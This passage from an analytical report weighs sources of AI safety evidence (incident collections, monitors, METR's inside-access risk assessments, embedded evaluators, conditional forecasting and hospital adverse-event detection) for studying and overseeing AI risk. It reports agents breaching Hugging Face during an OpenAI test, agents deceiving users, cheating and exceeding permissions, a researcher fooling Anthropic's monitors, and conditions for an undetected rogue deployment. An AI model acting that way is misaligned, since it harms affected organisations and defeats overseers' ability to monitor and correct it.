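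Anthropic had run the tests months before it found the breaches in a review, so reading the existing records earlier might have been worth more than adding a new source. But such records can be difficult to read. The Record reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from its breach, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

OpenAI's main problem was that information did not reach people who understood it and could stop the tests. Another alarm might have received the same response as the one on 27 June. To predict this failure, an assessor would have needed company information, such as who receives alerts and who has the authority to stop a test. OpenAI has since changed these rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert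 is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under those rules, false alarms could cause serious problems. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the breach, but this doesn't show how often the monitor sends the same alert about harmless runs. An assessor needs that rate to calculate a likelihood ratio. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after the incident and acknowledges that its later trace reviews benefited from hindsight. Detecting the incident that prompted the improvements is weaker evidence than detecting one the developers had never seen.

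The table also can't show how much harm a source prevented. Suppose a monitor stops 99 of 100 attempted breaches, and a victim reports the one it misses. A list of breaches would include only the one the victim reported and omit the 99 the monitor stopped. Ranking sources by how often they appear in the second column would therefore undervalue those that stop incidents early.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the Hugging Face timeline. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises for their investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The internal team's observation in May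 falls outside both periods, so the public evidence for the earliest warning comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Incident counts depend on whether anybody notices failures as well as on whether people are willing to report them. In Anthropic's case, a log compiled from victims' reports would have omitted at least two of the affected organisations. A company's own log would also have omitted the breaches until somebody reviewed the runs. Estimating how many incidents no source recorded would require overlapping records like those medical researchers have.

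METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much incident counts depend on what companies disclose. The collection contained 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own capability evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from a Google or Meta document. Ranking the companies by these figures would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

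The 18 incidents from METR's evaluations are also a selection. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. This selection is reasonable for studying how agents misbehave, but it makes the total of 44 incidents unsuitable for estimating how often they do.

According to METR, none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it. However, an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would have been much less likely to enter the collection. The incidents therefore show that monitoring can catch known kinds of misbehaviour, but they provide little evidence about how much a more skilful agent could hide. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed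 or chose not to report.

Unusually, Anthropic's review gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. It reports three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

Even the total number of runs may be the wrong denominator, because a model could reach a real system by accident only if its test environment had internet access, and the total doesn't show how many runs had it. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be one in 333. SC Media proposes that evaluators record each test's configuration, so that a customer who later hears of a fault can find out which tests it affected. Those records would also show how many runs had internet access.

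Public incident collections rarely have a denominator. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) assembled 346 incidents from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the following 20 months, an increase from about 19 a month to 84. The failure rate might have risen, but so might the number of users, the willingness to report failures or the thoroughness of the search. The paper's list of products doesn't help separate these explanations, because it has 9,688 entries for the earlier period and only 755 for the later one. Dividing incidents by products would imply that AI had become about 60 times as dangerous, which is implausible. OpenAI's forecasts from production data avoid this problem because OpenAI knows how many replies it examined.

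### When a past incident applies to a new product

Even an accurate incident record concerns one system in one setting. Tang and colleagues study when an incident is useful evidence about a different product. Two products may use the same technology but have different users and safeguards. But an incident in another industry may reveal a weakness that the product being assessed shares.

Their system, RiskLens, compares a product with past incidents and recommends the most relevant ones. A language model, GPT-4o, first describes each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A second model then calculates

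relevance = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text × similarity + b)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature i and 0 otherwise, and "similarity" measures how alike their written descriptions are. The β values are weights the model learns from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

For the examples, GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six criteria, including factual accuracy and contextual relevance. In later comparisons, a language-model judge preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those of a generic alternative 86.2% of the time. The figure was 85.3% for products from the following 20 months, so the method also worked beyond the period it had learned from.

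Tang and colleagues then had 21 people familiar with AI use the system to assess a product. Based on their comments, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The judge preferred the revised version to the generic alternative 91.4% of the time. But the researchers had also changed the judge's criteria, so the difference between 86.2% and 91.4% doesn't measure how much the new features helped.

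A language model rated the recommendations as relevant, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements against people's. This doesn't show that the recommended incidents predict what will go wrong. A stronger test would use only incidents from before a product's launch and check whether the product later had similar failures. Until someone runs that test, RiskLens is better suited to suggesting risks to investigate than to estimating how likely they are.

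The Hugging Face breach shows why safeguards belong among the features. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also ran without many of the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from its Codex coding product reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than 99%.

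If that figure is right, the breach is strong evidence about other research environments that give agents impossible tasks, but much weaker evidence about the same model in Codex. It still matters for the product, because if the failure rate is 100 times lower but there are 1,000 times as many sessions, the product will have ten times as many incidents. The figure also comes from OpenAI's own early tests, which used the kind of task that OpenAI already knew had caused trouble.

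### What METR learned inside four companies

Incidents become public when a company or a victim discloses them. Inside access lets an assessor look for problems before that happens. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

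METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity separately, and relied on private evidence more for some of these judgements than for others.

The judgement about means relied heavily on tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies about their internal use of agents. METR found that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

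To assess motive, METR used its collection of incidents and information about how the companies trained their models. It found that agents given hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. Of the 44 incidents, 24 came from public documents, 18 from tests on the shared models, and only two from private company reports. Because METR chose which incidents to include, these shares are only a rough guide, but they suggest access to the models contributed more than the companies' willingness to report incidents. METR gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

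The judgement about opportunity depended most on private information. METR concluded that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because each company's best model could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. METR learned this from details of the models' architecture, which outsiders with only chat access would struggle to confirm. The companies also stated that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. In the attack on Anthropic's monitors mentioned earlier, the METR researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the closest equivalent to a model's reasoning trace.

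That evidence may have quickly become outdated. OpenAI released Astra, which reportedly uses a looped architecture, four months after METR published its report. An assessor who relied on the earlier finding would need to ask about the architecture again.

METR says the access let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects required. This is some evidence that private information was valuable, although the claim comes from an update to METR's supporters. The exercise also doesn't show how much each item added, because METR did not publish what it would have concluded without them.

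Participation may also have affected what METR published. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR depends on good relationships with them and acknowledges that this influenced its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Companies could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether another company started the exercise and left.

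### How private evidence changed METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to measuring what private information adds, because in some of them METR recorded which objections it changed after Anthropic answered its questions.

The earliest is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed, and found few areas where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion.

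METR already had a lot of private information when it made this judgment. Anthropic had provided the unredacted report, an internal review, sample data from its tests, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR was judging the marginal value of a little more information, so its judgment isn't evidence that private information has little value overall. One of its conclusions, that the finding for Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1, did rely on redacted material.

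METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from March 2026, is more specific. METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The redacted information did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions. The answers changed several of its detailed judgements, though not always in Anthropic's favour:

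- METR dropped an objection about the model's greater willingness to help with safety research after Anthropic explained the cause.
- It downgraded an objection about training that might encourage power-seeking, from significant to minor. An automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, but Anthropic's staff had checked that those environments did not look more worrying than the rest.
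- It learned that an experiment on secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This slightly reduced its concern about that skill but made it slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.
- Information about changes in scale and training contributed to its view that good behaviour by the previous model was not strong evidence about the new one.

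So the ability to ask questions seems to have been more useful than reading the redacted passages. METR's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible did not depend much on either. But METR says it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Like a clean test result, that record is better evidence against frequent failures than against rare or well-hidden ones.

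Evidence from use and testing had a larger effect in another review. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, in which it counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

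Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluation results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. This is the clearest case in the three reviews of new evidence reversing a verdict. METR doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of evidence, and it has some interest in thinking that its evaluations matter.

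All three reviews concern one company that volunteered for scrutiny, and in each METR judged the risk to be very low. Private information might change more verdicts about models that are closer to being dangerous. Assessors could measure its effect by recording their estimated probability of harm before and after reading it.

### Testing before release or during training

METR's experience supports testing finished models, but the Hugging Face breach shows that those tests can come too late. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, outsiders should examine models while companies are still training them and using them internally.

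The facts of the breach support him. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. The harm happened during a test of the model's abilities. OpenAI's experiments with Codex suggest that testing the model in its product setting would have revealed the behaviour far less often. A review of the training runs could have found the growing tendency to cheat and probe, though perhaps only if the reviewers had known what to look for.

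Apollo Research (2026) also cites evaluation awareness as a reason to give evaluators deeper access, including white-box access. Outsiders could then confirm a developer's claims about its training without revealing trade secrets. It adds that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but that a specialist organisation can use its expertise on deceptive models at several companies. This would require outside assessment of training to become normal practice. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would carry out such assessments, but the main facts supporting the argument come from OpenAI.

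But the breach is a poor reason to stop testing finished models. Training continues to change a model, so an assessment of an early version may not describe the one that people use. Companies also add instructions, tools and safeguards before release, and OpenAI's results suggest that these additions can change the rate of dangerous behaviour a hundredfold. Only a test of the final configuration measures their combined effect. Release also exposes the model to malicious users, and a review of training can't substitute for seeing how the model responds to them.

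GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before its release, also took part in the breach. Transformer had described the model as cheating so much that its testers couldn't measure it. The tests revealed a tendency that contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, though they did not predict the attack. This fits what Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings. When the risk includes both internal use and public release, final tests and reviews of training are therefore more likely to complement each other than to replace each other.

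### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

After the breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within a company, examine their models and safety practices. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which evaluators may receive unfinished model versions, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff, depending on the assessment.

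Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each claim draws on a different source, but the claims are not independent. If models can hide their reasoning, the test results and records of internal use are also less reassuring.

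METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the limits of the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings.

These arrangements provide more access than a typical test before release, but how much the public learns depends on what the evaluators may publish. METR and Redwood had already each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public received a broad summary. The table compares the terms of this pilot with those of other recent assessments.

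| Assessment | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information from four companies | Companies could redact their information, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face breach | Six days on OpenAI's premises | OpenAI could redact information, but the investigators stated that they had noted every important redaction |
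| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort and company-owned devices | A broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

An invented example shows why disclosing redactions matters. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments find a serious fault, and companies remove half of these findings before publication. If evaluators can't disclose the removals, 90 of the public reports will show no serious fault, but 10 of those 90 will come from assessments that found one. A reader of an apparently clean report should therefore assume an 11% chance that the assessors found a serious fault. If evaluators always disclosed such removals, that chance would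 be zero for a clean report with no notice.

Apollo's agreement is better in this respect than the summer pilot. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, although it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion. The rule about staff is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

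This rule could matter a great deal because staff sometimes know about a problem before it appears in any formal record. The internal team that noticed the message board in May 2026 had the earliest known warning of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator who heard about it informally could have investigated immediately, but under Apollo's terms would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before telling the public.

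Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Anthropic has promised that kind of access to its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

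METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. A company could end that access by declining to work with METR again. An assessor reading an embedded evaluator's report should therefore ask who paid for it, who chose its scope and whether the evaluator could disclose every important redaction.

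## Asking forecasters which facts would change their minds

METR did not learn which of its judgements would change until Anthropic had answered its questions. An assessor still choosing what to request needs an estimate in advance, and can get one by asking well-informed people how much they expect each fact to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this on disagreements about the dangers of AI. Its questions mostly concern future events, such as a harmful incident, but the calculation is the same for a test report or a month of logs.

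### Scoring a fact before anyone knows it

The forecaster gives three probabilities: that some outcome U will happen, that an indicator event c will happen, and that U will happen if c does. The probability of U if c doesn't happen follows by arithmetic:

P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)] / [1 − P(c)]

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will cause a serious incident within a year. They also think there is a 20% chance that an outside test will show the model can disable its monitor, which would raise their estimate to 30%. If the test doesn't show this, their estimate should fall to (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30)/0.80 = 5%.

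McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the size of each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a move from an old probability q to a new probability p, it is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The score of the fact is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each one is:

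P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + [1 − P(c)] × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

With base-2 logarithms, the rise to 30% counts for 0.222 bits and the fall to 5% for 0.024, so the score is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits. The institute calls this the value of information, although it measures only the improvement that the forecaster expects in their own logarithmic score, without considering any decision or costs.

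Someone who is almost certain already has little left to learn, so their scores will be low for every fact. To correct for this, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the score of a perfect oracle, which would reveal whether U happens. That maximum is the entropy of U:

−P(U) log P(U) − [1 − P(U)] log[1 − P(U)]

At a probability of 10%, the maximum is 0.469 bits, so the outside test provides about 14% of it. The invented evaluation and telemetry in the release example would provide 22% and 28%.

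A finding that would change the forecast a lot can still score low if the forecaster thinks it is unlikely. A result that would raise the estimate from 10% to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing scores about 0.5% of the maximum.

Some versions of the method ask for all four probabilities, which may be inconsistent. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of someone who starts at 10%, thinks through a related fact, and finds that their answers imply 13%. Its formula counts that shift as information. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people believe, but it can mislead someone who is choosing data. A forecaster who says 13% whether or not the event happens would learn nothing from it, yet the formula gives the event 1.4% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this by asking for only three of the probabilities.

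### What the interviews produced

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that estimate a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for the best ideas and turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria.

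Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. They later gave fuller answers to 13 of them and to ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions that will be settled later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

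The best question was whether, by 2050, AI systems will have killed more than a million people without any human intending it, followed by a global response that experts consider ineffective. It achieved 6.34% of the maximum, even though it had failed the one-minute screening and the researchers added it back later. An assessor who ranks sources from quick impressions could easily discard the best one.

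The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems will be preventing many people from using their money, voting, moving freely or getting access to the internet, housing or jobs. It scored 3.55% of the maximum on average. One superforecaster gave it 25%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. By a rough calculation from the published scores, leaving out that answer would reduce the ninefold advantage to about sixfold. The researchers kept such answers because one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group.

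The comparison also favours the interviews somewhat, since the researchers picked most of the 13 questions for their promise and the others for their popularity. Websites don't choose questions to be informative about extinction. The task was also unusually hard because it involved tiny probabilities, hypothetical conditions and an outcome that may be 75 years away. The study is reasonable evidence that interviews can find better questions than selecting by popularity can, but its ranking of particular questions could easily change with eight different people.

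These scores are all stand-alone values. To find out how the events overlap, the researchers asked about all 16 combinations of four events happening or not happening. Seven superforecasters answered. As a group, they would be 10.7 times as worried if all four events happened and 0.3 times as worried if none did. An assessor needs answers like these to calculate marginal values, but collecting them is laborious.

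Writing the questions also takes a lot of work, though language models might do some of it. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small contest in 2023 whose judges didn't know who had written each question. On average, they found the questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative than those from people.

### Worried and sceptical forecasters want different facts

McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were much more worried about AI. On average the experts put the risk of extinction at 17%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The table shows what share of the maximum some events reached in each group.

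| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting or movement by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI investment is high but signs of safety are poor by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

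An aligned system is one that pursues the aims its developers intend. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference in the last two rows is large.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks looking for facts that would change their minds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group's highest-ranked facts tended to be about alignment. The sceptics ranked lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking highest. The two studies aren't independent, because the eight superforecasters took part in both and the concerned groups overlapped.

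Both groups did value one kind of safety data. One of the main questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one.

Two groups can both reason well and still produce different rankings. In an invented example, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster puts it at 20%. They agree on how likely each of two warning signs is, both in a world heading for catastrophe and in one that isn't.

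| | A deadly AI incident | Alignment still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if a catastrophe is coming | 30% | 95% |
| Probability if none is coming | 0.1% | 30% |
| Sceptic's new estimate if the sign appears | 23% | 0.3% |
| Sceptic's new estimate if it does not | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| Share of the maximum for the sceptic | 18% | 12% |
| Concerned forecaster's new estimate if the sign appears | 99% | 44% |
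| Concerned forecaster's new estimate if it does not | 15% | 1.8% |
| Share of the maximum for the concerned forecaster | 20% | 31% |

The sceptic is already almost sure that there is no danger, so good news about alignment changes little. Only an event that would be very surprising in a safe world can move the sceptic far. Good news would move the concerned forecaster much more. They think there is a 57% chance that researchers will solve alignment, which would cut their estimate from 20% to below 2%. In the real studies, the groups probably also disagreed about the probabilities in the first two rows, which would make their rankings differ even more.

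An assessor who averages such scores over a mixed panel may therefore get a list that suits no one on the panel. If one person will make the decision, that person's estimates should determine which data to request. If a report has to persuade both camps, it needs evidence that each would accept, and a dangerous-capability test may work better than either side's first choice.

### Why the two sides barely moved

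During the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their estimates. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

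The participants estimate that future facts won't help much either. Learning the answer to one of the best questions for 2030 would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by about 1.2 points. The institute points out that the small effect is partly unavoidable, because if a single answer could be expected to settle a large disagreement, people would already disagree less.

Another reason is that the two groups expect AI to transform the world at very different times. They give similar chances of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the median sceptic expects AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expects this in 2045. The sceptics can therefore learn little about the period they have in mind from anything that happens by 2030.

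Such small changes are common when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Predicted and actual changes of mind

All these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't received, and there are some signs that they don't. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one of McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another went from 1% to 4.2%, although no AI system had killed a million people or shut a population out of its bank accounts in that time. The researchers suggest that other events, or thinking through scenarios, may have been responsible. Both estimates rose about fourfold, while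 the superforecasters on average expected to multiply theirs by 2.4 if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI.

Even the direction of a predicted change can depend on how the question is worded. The experts said they would be 1.9 times as worried if AI cut people off from money or voting. But in the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group said a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents would make them less worried, mostly because society would then take the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the small sample or the different kinds of incident could explain the contrast.

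A better test is to survey people before and after a real result. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The result came from a randomised trial in which Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025.

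| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

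The result surprised most of the panel, but only 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimates. Those who were more surprised were no more likely to do so. Six of the 15 who had predicted the trial best lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. Leaving an estimate unchanged could still be reasonable, because the trial's percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. That can rule out the large benefit forecasters expected, but not a modest one.

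Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial with newer models would imply. If 25% of the people with language models succeeded and 5% of the others did, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The published results give group medians, which don't show whether each forecaster changed their mind as they had predicted. The trial alone may not explain the fall to 0.2%, since the forecasters had also seen one another's answers and three months of other news. Withholding the trial result from a random half of them would have separated its effect from the others.

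### Turning test scores into risk estimates

Forecasters can also estimate how much a test score should change the probability of harm. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how particular AI abilities would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

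Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts had predicted their own reactions correctly, estimates of the risk should then have risen to around 1.5%.

Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after that, and the median was still 0.3%. The panel was different, so this isn't a direct test, but the survey's definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, which should have raised the estimate. Perhaps many of the forecasters hadn't heard about o3's score, or were counting on safeguards. They may also have decided, once a model had passed the test, that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought. That last explanation would be the biggest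 problem for the method, because it would mean that a fact can lose much of its predicted value once it comes true.

Calculating the scores also requires a probability for the event itself, and forecasters have made errors in both directions. They expected language models to help novices in the laboratory much more than the models actually did. Yet in an earlier tournament, models scored higher on several benchmarks than forecasters expected, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters still made the best predictions of the laboratory trial, while the virologists made the worst. An assessor therefore can't assume that either forecasting skill or technical knowledge is enough, and might do well to ask for both.

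The 2025 study also suggests that information about safeguards can matter as much as a test of ability. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert would put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate would fall to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. An assessor who had only the test result could therefore overestimate the risk threefold.

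*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also used a forecasting survey to infer risk from AI's abilities. Such surveys are slow compared with the release of new models. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 attempt by SaferAI to simulate the experts with language models, which would make it easy to repeat the questions after every evaluation. But simulated experts that run on the same model would probably share most of their errors.

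## Head-to-head comparisons of safety data sources in medicine

Hospitals and drug regulators have used several safety data sources side by side for decades, so medical researchers can apply them to the same patients and count what turns up in each one, whereas a forecaster can only predict how much a source will reveal.

### Three ways of finding harm in the same hospitals

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three sources of safety data on 795 randomly chosen patients admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. The first was each hospital's voluntary incident reports. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, an automated search for signs of harm in the codes that hospitals assign at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, a structured review of patients' records.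 Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a drug. When they find one, they check whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor reviews their findings.

| Severity | Record review | Automated indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (temporary harm) | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| 2 | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
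| 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (death) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All events | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Record review found 90% of the 393 events, the indicators 9% and voluntary reports 1%. Neglect is unlikely to explain the low share from voluntary reports, because all three hospitals had well-established safety programmes. But the 1% may be unusually low. A 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* found that voluntary reports catch about 4% of the events that trigger-based review finds.

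At one hospital, a local team also examined everything on file about each patient, including financial and long-term health records. Judged against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, the indicators 5.8% and voluntary reports none. Both kinds of review relied on written records, so neither could find unrecorded harm. The institute that developed the trigger tool partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

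The same hospital tried a second automated search that used many more diagnostic codes. It identified 46.6% of harmed patients, eight times as many as the indicators did, but it also wrongly flagged 9.9% of unharmed patients, compared with 1.5% for the indicators. As with scaffolding in AuditBench, much of a source's measured value depended on how people searched it.

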